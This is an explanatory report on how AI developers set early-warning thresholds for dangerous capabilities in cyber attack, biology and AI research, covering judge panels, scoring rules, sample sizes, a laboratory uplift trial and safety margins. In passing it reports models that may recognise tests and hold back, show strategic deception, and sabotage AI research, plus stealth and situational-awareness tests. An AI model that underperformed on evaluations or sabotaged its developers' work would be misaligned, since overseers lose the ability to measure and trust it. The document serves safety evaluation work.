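| Body of work | Sort samples of real work into levels without seeing the scores | At the score where a sample becomes more likely than not to belong to the higher level | No, unless human work can stand in for a model's |

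The last three methods need real candidates, so a developer can't use them to place a level that no model has reached. They are more useful for the lower warning threshold, because some existing models may already be close to it. Specialists could read logs of older models' break-ins without seeing the scores and pick out those that fit the description. Logs from human hacking teams might serve as examples of the level itself, although people and models fail in different ways.

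In the bookmark method, the pass mark can be higher than the number of the page where a judge stops. Cizek and colleagues give the example of a British reading test worth 50 points, with a booklet that had one question or score point to a page. All twelve judges placed their bookmarks within the first six pages, but the pass mark came out at about 15 because a pupil with a two-in-three chance of success on the sixth page also picks up points on harder questions further on.

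Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried something close to a bookmark exercise for cyber attacks. They used Cybench, a set of hacking challenges that lists how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. They chose five, with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each challenge, cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with the help of a model that could solve that challenge but none harder. The researchers gave them a baseline of 25% for a group without a model. The experts estimated 30–35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest challenges.

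A developer could turn these estimates into a pass mark by deciding what chance of success it would tolerate. If it chose 40%, the warning would go off at the easiest challenge for which the experts' average exceeded 40%. This would leave the experts to judge how dangerous a model is and the developer to decide how much danger is too much. The pilot is too small to support a real threshold. The experts had 15 minutes for each challenge, only seven of them answered every question, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. Zieky and Perie recommend using 10 to 15 judges and checking that all of them understand the task before the real work starts.

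### An Angoff panel for twelve break-ins

The Angoff method is the natural choice for a level that no model has reached, because it requires no test results. Ferrara, Perie and Johnson's *Matching the Judgmental Task with Standard Setting Panelist Expertise* lists among the method's advantages that a testing programme can use it before anyone sits the test.

Suppose that four of the twelve water-plant break-ins require only a foothold in the office network, four require control of several office computers, and four require access to the pump controls. The judges read the description of the model at the warning. For each break-in, they estimate the chance that this model would complete it on a single attempt. Their average estimates, invented for this example, are 0.9 for each of the easy break-ins, 0.6 for the medium ones and 0.2 for the hard ones. The pass mark is the number of break-ins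 the model would complete on average:

(4 × 0.9) + (4 × 0.6) + (4 × 0.2) = 3.6 + 2.4 + 0.8 = 6.8

No model can score 6.8, so the developer has to choose between six and seven. Cizek advises rounding up, which is sensible for a professional licence, where a low pass mark lets in unqualified people. For a warning, rounding up is the lenient choice, because a slightly more capable model can then avoid triggering it.

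A simpler version of the method has judges answer only yes or no for each task. Panel members tend to find this easier, but it rounds every probability to zero or one. In this example, they would say yes to the easy and medium break-ins and no to the hard ones, and the mark would rise to eight. In an extreme case that Cizek and colleagues describe, a borderline candidate has a 70% chance of getting each question right, so consistent judges will answer yes each time and set the pass mark at a perfect score.

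Judges can also disagree more than the average indicates. For example, a panel of three might agree about the easy break-ins but not about the others.

| Judge | Easy | Medium | Hard | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.6 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 6.8 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 8.4 |

The average is 6.9, close to the original mark, but the judges' marks are nearly three break-ins apart. Replacing C with another judge who shared A's views would lower the average to exactly 6 and change which models set off the alarm. Judge C may also have a different model in mind, one that already finds its way to the pump controls without help. If so, the panel should go back to the description instead of averaging the marks.

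Real panels vary by similar amounts. Cizek reproduces the ratings of 13 judges who estimated how many of 100 minimally competent candidates would answer each of ten questions correctly. On one question, their first estimates ran from 40 to 100. After a second round, the range of the judges' individual pass marks narrowed from 57–82% to 63–79%, while the panel's average hardly changed. Cizek warns that convergence isn't always a good sign, because one forceful member may have persuaded the others. A developer should publish the spread of the judges' marks along with the average, and have the judges write down their first estimates before any discussion.

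### What counts as completing a task

The judges on this panel estimated a model's chance of solving a task in a single attempt. AI developers often count a task as solved if the model succeeds once in several attempts, and that scoring rule changes which model just meets the pass mark.

If a model succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts, its chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For an even chance of solving the task, *p* must equal 1 − 0.5<sup>1/*n*</sup>. With one attempt, the model needs a success rate of 50%. With ten, the number Anthropic allowed Claude 3 Opus, it needs about 6.7%. With 200, it needs about 0.35%, or one success in 289 attempts.

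Any of these rules can be right, depending on the attack. Criminals who can try the same trick on thousands of companies need only an occasional success, so a test that allows many attempts represents them well. Someone attacking a single water plant may have only one chance, because a failed attempt would alert the staff. A model that succeeds once in 289 attempts is of little use to that person, even though it has an even chance of passing the task under the 200-attempt rule.

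A pass mark can be badly wrong if the judges and testers assume different numbers of attempts. If testers gave the model in the example ten attempts at each break-in, its chance on a hard one would rise from 20% to 89%, and its expected total from 6.8 to about 11.6. A model that scored 6.8 with ten attempts would be far weaker than the one the judges had described. It could succeed on only about 21% of its attempts at an easy break-in, 9% at a medium one and 2% at a hard one. Using a single-attempt pass mark with a ten-attempt test would therefore cause frequent false alarms. It would be more dangerous if judges assumed ten attempts and testers allowed one, because the pass mark would be nearly twelve and the warning would probably come too late.

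### How much a dozen tasks can prove

More attempts at the same tasks show how well a model does on those tasks, but provide little evidence about tasks left out of the test. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of different tasks, and cyber tests usually have few.

Gemini 3 Pro, for example, failed all 13 of Google DeepMind's simulated end-to-end attacks. If the 13 were a random sample of all the attacks that matter, a model that could complete 21% of those attacks would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 13, because 0.79<sup>13</sup> is roughly 0.05. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the model's success rate is therefore about 21%, so 13 failures are compatible with a model that can complete one such attack in five.

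To lower the bound to 5%, a developer would need to test the model on 59 different tasks and see it fail every one. With only four tasks, like the hard break-ins in the Angoff example, the bound is 53%. Middling scores are no more precise. If a model completes seven of twelve tasks, it might plausibly be able to complete anywhere from 28% to 85% of similar tasks.

All these figures assume random sampling, which no developer can credibly claim. Vendors build the tasks they know how to build, and these may be easier or harder than real attacks. The 21% figure therefore understates the true uncertainty by an unknown amount.

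METR's template offers a way around the problem. Testers look for tasks that seem to be prerequisites for the dangerous capability, so that a model that can't do them very likely lacks it. They then try hard to get the model to succeed, including by fine-tuning it and having several copies work together. If a model can't cross between networks even with this help, it can't attack the pumps by itself, and a developer can conclude this without running 59 tasks. But the developer must have good reason to believe that the task really is a prerequisite and that no attacker would get more out of the model.

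### The cost of each mistake

A developer with a recommended mark of 6.8 still has to weigh the risk of missing a model that matches the description against the risk of raising the alarm over one that falls well short of it. Suppose the weaker model completes easy, medium and hard break-ins with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.05, for an average score of 4.2. If success on one break-in is independent of success on the others, each model's score will vary as follows.

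| Pass mark | Chance of missing the borderline model | Chance of a false alarm over the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 41% | 4% |
| 6 | 17% | 17% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% |
| 4 | 1% | 70% |

A pass mark of seven, rounded up from 6.8, would therefore miss the model the judges had in mind about two times in five. If the developer is equally likely to meet a borderline model or a weaker one, and considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad, the best mark is six. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the best mark is five, and if it is ten times as bad, four. Weaker models may be much more common than borderline ones, which would raise the best mark.

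The ratio is hard to estimate. A company can roughly estimate the cost of a false alarm, but a miss matters only if the model reaches the dangerous level before the next assessment and someone then uses it to cause harm. That sequence is unlikely, but it might leave a city without its water supply. Even a cautious estimate of that harm probably justifies a pass mark below the one the judges recommend.

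Cizek would like panels to discuss the consequences of the pass mark during training. D'Brot, in *A System of Performance Standards*, would rather leave them to a separate policy review after the panel has finished. D'Brot argues that judges who worry about the consequences may bias their estimates and sway the rest of the group. The separate review seems better for AI companies, because some of the best-qualified judges are likely to work for the developer and to know that a low mark could delay a product. If the panel estimates only what the borderline model can do, and managers then adjust the mark, anyone reading the record can see how far the managers moved it and in which direction.

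The Hofstee method, a compromise method used in schools, would be a bad choice here. Judges name the lowest and highest acceptable pass marks and the lowest and highest acceptable failure rates. Limiting the failure rate is reasonable for a school system, which can't hold back most of its pupils. But an AI company using this method would base its safety threshold partly on how many of its models it could tolerate crossing that threshold.

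### Do methods made for pupils work for models?

These methods rely on judges who remember real borderline candidates, but AI specialists have no such memories for a level that no model has reached. Pupils also tend to learn easier skills before harder ones, whereas models' abilities may vary less regularly across tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) includes this regularity in what it calls generality. A model might write excellent attack code but fail to notice that it is already inside the network. If models are this uneven, judges have no "borderline model" to picture.

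Experience doesn't help teachers very much, so the lack of it matters less than one might think. Cizek and colleagues report a study in which teachers who knew both the test and the pupils were not very accurate at predicting how borderline pupils would do. A 1993 report on the US national test called the Angoff method "fundamentally flawed", partly because judges might be unable to form or keep a stable idea of a borderline candidate. Cizek replied that researchers had hardly tested these claims, and predicted that the method would remain in wide use. The method is therefore contested even before it is applied to AI. Testers have kept it because they need a pass mark and can at least explain how they arrived at this one.

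Unevenness is a more serious problem. For example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates risk from Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on Cybench, where the model had solved 55% of 37 challenges, or about 20. The paper conservatively counts the benchmark's five remaining challenges as failures, for a score of 20 out of 42. It then assumes that the model could solve the 20 easiest challenges and bases the risk estimate on the hardest of those. If the model's successes were scattered across the range of difficulty, the paper could have based its estimate on the wrong challenge.

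The assumption looks roughly right within a single field. Murray and colleagues say that models rarely solve a Cybench challenge that took people a long time without also solving the quicker ones. In the government tests they cite, all five models reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 challenges that had taken the fastest human team up to 32 minutes, and the models solved only a few of the longer ones. That still leaves room for up to three surprising failures and a few surprising successes. The order is much less dependable across different skills. In OpenAI's biology tests, its models beat experts at virology troubleshooting but not at correcting published procedures.

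The objection is therefore strongest against a single total that treats all tasks as interchangeable, as Anthropic's 2023 autonomy threshold did. A score of seven might include all four break-ins that reach the pump controls, or none of them. A developer can deal with this by adding a second trigger, so that the warning goes off at a total of six or whenever the model reaches the pump controls without help. METR's rule that one high score is enough works similarly. Each extra trigger makes false alarms more likely, so it should correspond to an important sentence in the description.

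Judges can also set the pass mark without imagining a borderline model. In the item-descriptor matching method that Ferrara and colleagues propose, judges decide which level's description best fits the skills each task requires. When the tasks are put in order of difficulty, the matches usually alternate between two levels for a stretch in the middle, and the pass mark goes there. Security specialists would probably find this easier than estimating probabilities, since their work involves thinking about what an attack requires. However, ordering the tasks requires results from earlier models or people, and when Ferrara and colleagues described the method, nobody had studied how judges reason when they use it.

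AI developers also have an advantage over schools, because they can keep old models and retest them. Before a panel sets a mark for a model that doesn't exist, the developer could describe an existing model to the judges and ask them to predict how many of the twelve break-ins it will complete. If they predict seven and it completes three, the developer learns, before relying on the new mark, that either the description was misleading or the judges can't yet turn descriptions into scores.

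## Testing whether the warning stands in for the dangerous capability

A panel can carefully set a pass mark for a test that has little to do with the dangerous capability. In the water-plant example, specialists might agree exactly on how many of the twelve simulated break-ins a borderline model would complete. The warning would still be worthless if models that succeed on a sealed network were no more likely than others to succeed against a real plant. Whether success on the test predicts success against a real plant is an empirical question that a panel can't settle by discussion.

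### The argument behind a low score

Suppose a new model completes three of the twelve break-ins, well below the warning threshold of six. The developer concludes that the model cannot help criminals shut down a water plant and will not gain that ability before the next assessment. That conclusion depends on four claims.

1. The tasks represent the threat. If real attackers usually get in by deceiving employees, and none of the twelve break-ins involves an employee, a low score is weak evidence about the real attack.
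2. The score reflects what the model can do. Three has to be close to the most that anybody could get out of the model, including an attacker with better tools and more time than the testers had.
3. A low score means that the dangerous capability is absent. There must be no way for the model to help with the real attack without the skills it lacked in the test.
4. The warning comes before the level. Models have to reach six break-ins before they become dangerous, and early enough for the developer to prepare.

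Each of these needs its own evidence, because any one can be false while the others are true. Even a perfectly realistic simulation gives a misleading score if the testers use the model badly.

Testers can easily underestimate a model without noticing. *Dangerous Capability Evals*, an undated talk about Google DeepMind's tests from the time of Gemini 1.5, reports that scores on most tests rose by about 20% from Gemini 1.0 Ultra to Gemini 1.5 Pro, released within about three months of each other. When staff then tried to push the scores up, they gained roughly another 30% within a few weeks. Anyone who had relied on the earlier scores would have underestimated the model by more than a generation's progress. Developers have since put more work into elicitation, so tests probably miss less of a model's capability now, but a new tool or technique can always raise its performance above what was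 measured. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and hold back. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the AI commentator thezvi reports that Google's October 2026 model is much more aware of tests than its predecessors, with unclear effects on its results.

### Necessary but not sufficient

A low score means the dangerous capability is absent only if that capability requires the skill being tested. A model with the skill need not have the capability. Opening a safe, for example, requires steady hands, so shaky hands rule someone out, but most people with steady hands can't open a safe.

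Suppose that ten out of 100 models are dangerous. All ten pass a certain test, because the attack requires the skill the test measures, but so do 45 of the 90 harmless models. A model that fails is then certainly harmless, while a model that passes has a 10-in-55 chance of being dangerous, or about 18%. Now suppose that the harmless models improve until 85 of them pass. The test still rules out every model that fails, but only five now fail. A model that passes has a 10-in-95 chance of being dangerous, or about 11%, which is barely above the 10% chance it had before the test.

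Poor elicitation makes the test less reliable even for ruling out danger. In the original example, if two of the ten dangerous models fail because the testers gave them bad tools, a total of 47 models fail, and about 4% of those are dangerous. That is lower than the 10% the developer started with, but it isn't zero.

Anthropic relied on this one-way logic when it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

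Google DeepMind has applied the same logic to models that might work against their developers. It argues that a model could do severe harm by sabotaging code, research or a company's decisions only if it had two abilities. The model would need basic situational awareness, meaning that it could work out its own circumstances and use them, and it would need to be able to hide its actions as well as the most skilled people. In one of the tests, the model's settings limit how much it can write at a time, and it can finish the task only by noticing the limit and changing the settings. In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. Outside testers had found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind nevertheless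 considered severe harm very unlikely, because the model lacked the skills to cause it.

This argument is sensible as long as both skills are necessary. Sabotage would require less stealth at a company that gave a model wide access and rarely checked its work, so a score that was reassuring at one company might not be at another.

People who misuse a model can supply the skills it lacks. If one attacker already knows how to get from the office network to the pump controls, a model that always fails at that step could still make the attack possible by doing the rest. A task is therefore a prerequisite only if the attack needs it and the people in the harm scenario can't do it themselves. Developers who call a task a prerequisite usually defend the claim that the attack needs it. It is harder to show that the attackers can't do it themselves, because that depends on who they are.

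### Biology: from multiple choice to the laboratory

Google DeepMind says the information covered by its own multiple-choice biology tests is "necessary, but not sufficient" for helping someone cause harm, and it treats a low score as an indirect sign of lower risk. It also calls model evaluations "highly uncertain proxies for actual harm", especially when success depends on tacit knowledge.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest public randomised trial of how far a model's ability to answer questions translates into help with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They attempted five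 tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

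Success meant completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models completed all three (5.2%), as did five with only the internet (6.6%). Chance could easily explain this difference.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Those with models also finished the task about six days sooner. In the later tasks, which the researchers divided into 22 steps, the group with models had the higher completion rate on 21.

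Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that access to the models multiplies a novice's chance of success by 1.4 for a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and by 1.32 for the whole core sequence (0.69 to 2.35). The internet group's success rate was 6.6%, so the second estimate implies a rate of about 9% with a model, though anything from 5% to 15% would fit the data. They planned this analysis only after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the original comparison.

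The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so its headline result does not prove that the models made no difference. The chance was this low because both groups did far worse than the researchers had planned for when they designed the trial, which assumed success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them.

The trial is still strong evidence against inferring danger from a high test score. The researchers had chosen the models for their results on biology tests, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, had beaten the average expert at virology troubleshooting. Yet novices who used the models for eight weeks gained little at best. They could also use Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic had just activated stronger safeguards. The result doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong, since the upper end of the interval is a large increase. The frameworks also don't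 settle whether a rise from 7% to 15% would count as "significant" or "meaningful" help.

An early-warning threshold depends on a low score ruling the capability out, which the trial can't confirm. To test that, researchers would have to add a third group using models that score low on the biology tests, and check that this group gained nothing. Weaker models might help with growing cells about as much as strong ones do, in which case the tests would be measuring the wrong thing.

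Hong and colleagues suggest that tests overstate the benefit to novices because experts write the questions. An expert knows the right terms and can tell when an answer is wrong, but a novice often can't. In the DNA task, the models frequently suggested the wrong sequences and materials. People who used the models ordered materials sooner, but were correct about as often as people without them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Confidence in the models fell among people who had them and rose among people who didn't.

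The participants may also have used the models poorly. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture. Use ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. But the heavier users were no more successful at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap. A determined attacker could practise for months, which is one reason the researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. In other respects the trial was easier than a real project, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous process.

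### What the 2025 models can show about later ones

The eight-week trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared six months later. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after making Gemini 4 Argon widely available, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. At that pace, developers will have replaced the models in a trial like this by the time its results are published.

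Some of the trial's findings will probably last longer than others. Newer models may stop making mistakes such as choosing the wrong DNA sequence. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on a test of DNA cloning, though it found no significant change on virology troubleshooting. If that improvement carries over to the laboratory, it would remove one of the obstacles that novices met in the trial. But judging by eye whether cells are healthy may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from written advice, so more accurate advice from a model might not help people learn it much more easily.

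The estimate of 1.4 therefore applies only to the models and users of 2025, and a model released in late 2026 might add more than the estimate's upper limit of 2.62. The reason for doubt still applies to later models. Unless somebody shows that the link between biology tests and laboratory success has become stronger, a higher score on the same tests is poor evidence of greater uplift.

### Cyber: single skills and whole attacks

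Cyber tests can come much closer to the real danger than questions about laboratory procedures do, because they can use working copies of real systems, such as web servers. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra on a real browser.

Most testing has been less realistic than that. According to the speaker in *Dangerous Capability Evals*, the challenges Google DeepMind used at the time were toy examples designed mainly for entertainment and training. The company later used reports of real attacks to identify the skills attackers need, and had new challenges built around those skills. This gives it a stronger argument that the tasks represent the threat. The last step in that argument is that AI would make sophisticated attacks cheaper by automating these skills, which Google DeepMind still presents as a belief.

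Gemini 3 Pro's results show that a model can do well on tests of single skills and still fail to carry out a full attack. It solved 11 of the 12 hardest single-skill challenges but completed none of the 13 simulated attacks that combine several stages. Outside testers likewise found that it was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but still had difficulty with hard tasks.

Arithmetic explains part of the gap. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated attack with 32 steps. Suppose a model must complete the steps in order and has the same chance of success at each one. The table shows how small differences in that chance affect the model's odds of completing the whole attack.

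| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 | The same, if a person can fix one failed step | Average steps completed before the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 16% | 9 |
| 95% | 19% | 52% | 15 |
| 98% | 52% | 87% | 23 |

A model that succeeds at each step nine times in ten would do very well on single-skill challenges but almost always fail at a whole attack with many steps. A slightly more reliable model would complete the whole attack about half the time. Counting only complete attacks therefore gives poor early warning, because a developer would see repeated failure and then, perhaps within one generation of models, regular success. Single-skill challenges have the opposite fault, because models solve nearly all of them long before they can carry out an attack.

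The average number of steps rises more steadily, from 9 to 15 to 23, so it makes a better warning than either. Testers need only record where each attempt stopped, as OpenAI did with its simulated online shop. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a failure early in an attack may alert the defenders, so a developer couldn't use the figures in the table directly. But the pattern should hold for any long chain of steps.

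The column in which a person fixes one step is the most worrying because it bears on uplift. At 95% reliability per step, fixing one failed step raises the chance of a complete attack from 19% to 52%. A test in which the model works alone can therefore place it far below the level even though an attacker of modest skill, stepping in only once, could succeed more than half the time. Testers could measure this by repeating the simulation with a helper of stated ability.

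Comparing scores across companies is even less reliable. Hindustan Times reports that GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both scored 68% on CWE-bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI had designated Astra as Critical. Google DeepMind said in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by thezvi, that it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was "approaching" the company's own cyber level. The companies define their levels differently, and two models with the same score on one benchmark may not be equally capable. Still, no one could have predicted either company's conclusion from the 68% score alone.

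### AI research: does a low score rule out acceleration?

At the time of the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google had two critical capability levels for AI research. A model reached the automation level if it could fully replace any team at Google that works on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. It reached the acceleration level if its use had made AI progress substantially faster than in the past.

Google DeepMind used one benchmark for both. RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning research tasks that each take a person several hours, such as predicting how a model's performance changes with its size. The company left out two tasks that require internet access. On each of the other five, it gave Gemini 3 Pro 16 attempts of up to two hours and generally counted the best one. The model scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two of the five tasks, but its overall score was still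 "substantially below the alert threshold".

Google DeepMind concluded from this that the model had reached neither level. It argued that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model that scores low on it is unlikely to meaningfully speed up AI progress.

This reasoning is good for the automation level, because a model that can't do part of a job can't do all of it. It is weaker for the acceleration level, because the benchmark is narrow. A model could do badly on five long research tasks and still save researchers a lot of time on other work, such as finding bugs, writing routine code or summarising results. RE-Bench also tests the model working alone, although most researchers who use AI work alongside it.

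A model could well accelerate research before it can fully automate it. If a model takes over a fraction *f* of the work and does it instantly, the remaining work takes 1 − *f* of the original time, so research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Taking over a fifth of the work speeds research up by 25%. A model that took over half would double the pace, yet still be a long way from replacing every researcher on a team.

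That formula assumes that only researchers' time limits progress. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments to run, a model that does half of the researchers' work cuts the total time by only a quarter, so the project goes a third faster. A company could therefore automate a large share of its researchers' work without coming close to doubling the pace of progress, so the two have to be measured separately.

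In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, though some components of the work were becoming automated while people remained involved. It had assessed automation across the whole company, so it no longer had to infer acceleration from a benchmark alone. A developer can measure acceleration this directly only in AI research, because the people whose work might speed up are its own staff. But by the time a company observes that progress has accelerated, the model has already reached the capability level, so any early warning has to come from another source.

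The benchmark inference is partly defensible. Google DeepMind sets its alert threshold below full automation, so falling well short of the alert shows more than that a model can't replace a whole team. Perhaps any model good enough to accelerate research substantially would also score above the alert. Google DeepMind could check this by comparing its past models' RE-Bench scores with the time they saved its researchers. The inference would fail if a model that scored below the alert had saved them a lot of time. The model's RE-Bench results also came from runs using an agent program, or scaffold, that Google DeepMind adopted from METR with minimal changes, and more work on elicitation might have raised them.

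The benchmark also covers only part of Google DeepMind's concerns about AI research. The company lists four: that malicious actors could develop dangerous AI more easily, that developers might come to depend on systems they can't trust, that automation could upset the balance of power between countries or companies, and that progress could outpace society's ability to respond. Even a model that is not a fast researcher could pose the trust problem if people relied on it heavily and it made subtle changes to their work. Outside testers, who examined this separately, found that Gemini 3 Pro was better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research but did not consistently succeed when the sabotage took several steps.

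In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, thezvi noted that Gemini 3.1 Pro improved again in AI research in February 2026 without setting off any new alerts. That is reasonably reassuring about full automation, but it doesn't show how much faster the model made the people who used it.

### Should the tests be as hard as the danger?

Evaluators have complained that their own tests are too easy. The speaker in *Dangerous Capability Evals* saw a particular lack of very difficult cyber challenges, and thought that only tests set at the dangerous level of capability would convince the people involved that they had to act.

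The obvious reply, which the speaker also accepted, is that an early-warning test is meant to be easier than the dangerous task it stands in for. A test that models can pass only once they are dangerous gives no advance warning.

Easy tests are enough as long as models fail them, but once models pass, the developer needs harder tests near the dangerous capability level to find out how much margin is left. Google DeepMind had harder tests ready in cyber when it needed them, but Anthropic had none in biology.

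But the reply doesn't address another of the speaker's complaints, that the link between the tests and the harm scenarios was "very rough". An easier test should be a simpler version of the real attack, like the fake Anthropic service without the step of registering a web address. A hacking puzzle designed for fun may be easier than a real attack but mostly unrelated to it. Models might then pass it years before they are dangerous, or become dangerous without passing it.

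The talk also describes ways to learn more from tests that models still fail. Testers can measure, in bits of information, how much help a model needs to succeed. If a model offers eight suggestions at a difficult step and a person picks the best, the person contributes at most three bits, because three yes-or-no choices can single out one option in eight. A model that needs this help at four steps needs up to 12 bits in all, compared with up to six for a model that needs it at two. Testers can also split the task into smaller parts and predict success on the whole from success on each, or measure how likely the model was to produce a human's solution.

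A fall in the number of bits of help a model needs would show progress towards the dangerous capability before any model completed the task unaided. Google DeepMind hoped to plot this number over time and predict when the test would trigger. The method would also help measure uplift, since a person with a little knowledge could already use a model that needs only a few bits of help. However, picking the best of eight suggestions, which counts as three bits, takes judgement, and the laboratory trial shows that novices may lack it. The same number of bits can therefore be more useful from an expert than from a beginner.

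### When the warnings came

The claim that warnings come before the level is the only one of the four that readers can check by comparing dates. The table shows when companies publicly reported a warning and when they reported the level it was meant to precede.

| Level | Warning reported | Level reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology | Early 2025: models "on the cusp" | July 2025, as a precaution |
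| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | February 2025: next model might need ASL-3 safeguards | May 2025, as a precaution |
| Google, cyber | May 2025: alert threshold reached | Not confirmed; could not rule out "approaching" it in October 2026 |
| Google, CBRN | August 2025: alert threshold reached | Not ruled out at first, then judged not reached; could not rule out "approaching" it for biology in October 2026 |
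| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 | February 2026: increasingly hard to rule out | Not reported before Anthropic replaced the threshold |
| OpenAI, Critical in cyber | 7 August 2026: could not rule it out | 1 September 2026 |

OpenAI gave about five months' notice in biology, and Anthropic gave about three. Anthropic's warning came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the company saw a "substantial probability" that its next model might need ASL-3 safeguards. Both companies then acted as a precaution, so the real interval between the warning and the capability could be much longer. Google's cyber alert came 17 months before its October 2026 statement, and in that time the company changed both the definition of the level and the models it tested. It is also hard to tell how "approaching" the level differs from reaching an alert threshold, because reaching the threshold already means that a model may soon reach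 the level.

OpenAI's cyber designation in September 2026 is the only case in which a developer reported that a model had reached a level, rather than that nobody could rule it out. The public had 25 days' notice of the designation.

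## Sizing the safety margin and revising the threshold

Twenty-five days is little time to prepare for a model that can break out of a well-defended browser. How much notice a warning gives depends on the size of its safety margin and on how fast models improve. Developers have stated margins in score, effective compute and time, but they have since dropped most of the figures they published.

### Score, compute and time

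In the water-plant example, the margin is four break-ins, from six at the warning to ten at the level. To plan, the developer also has to estimate when a model will close that gap. This requires converting break-ins into effective compute, and effective compute into months, and both conversions are unreliable.

Under version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic counted a model as having four times the effective compute of an older one if its improvement on relevant tasks matched what the older one would have gained from four times the training compute. Suppose that each fourfold increase triples the odds that a model completes a typical break-in. A model with even odds completes six of the twelve on average. After one fourfold increase it completes nine, after two about 10.8, and after three about 11.6. Each increase adds fewer break-ins than the last because scores flatten near the top of a test.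 On these assumptions, getting from six break-ins to ten takes about 7.6 times the effective compute.

In Anthropic's illustration of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so the margin of four break-ins would last about eleven months. At double the normal pace, it would last five and a half. If a fourfold increase in effective compute multiplied the odds by nine instead of three, the margin would last five and a half months at the normal pace and less than three at the doubled pace. A developer that knows its margin in break-ins may therefore be wrong by a factor of four about how long that margin will last.

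Effective compute is also hard to measure. Anthropic called it an open research question and said the company might replace the concept. Anthropic had no way to express the gains from fine-tuning and better prompting in the same unit, so it counted those in calendar time.

A margin in perplexity, the measure OpenAI proposed for shared thresholds, would at least not depend on how many hard tasks a test contains. But OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that laboratories' values are hard to compare and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch. Outsiders can't check the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. A model that learns to reason for an hour before answering may become much better at planning an attack while its perplexity barely changes,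 and the margin would then look intact.

### The published intervals and buffers

| Framework | When the company tests or reports | Margin below the level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Sixfold effective compute |
| Google, 2024 | Every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning | The same as the interval |
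| Anthropic, 2025 | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of fine-tuning and elicitation | "Sufficiently below", with no figure |
| Google, April 2026 | Before the first external release of a new frontier model, and again for a version that is materially more capable | "Marginally earlier", with no figure |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months | No figure |

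Anthropic's original figures worked together best because the sixfold buffer was larger than the fourfold interval, which let training continue while staff ran the tests. Google made the buffer equal to the interval, so a model that fell just short of the warning threshold could reach the critical capability level (CCL) as the next round of tests began, leaving no time to run them or prepare safeguards. Google also estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

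Neither company showed that its tests provided the buffer. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that its techniques couldn't confidently predict a buffer, and that for one domain it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities rose fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

One rule from the 2025 policy should have been kept. If a model was "just barely below" a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. The allowed increase would then depend on how much margin the model had left.

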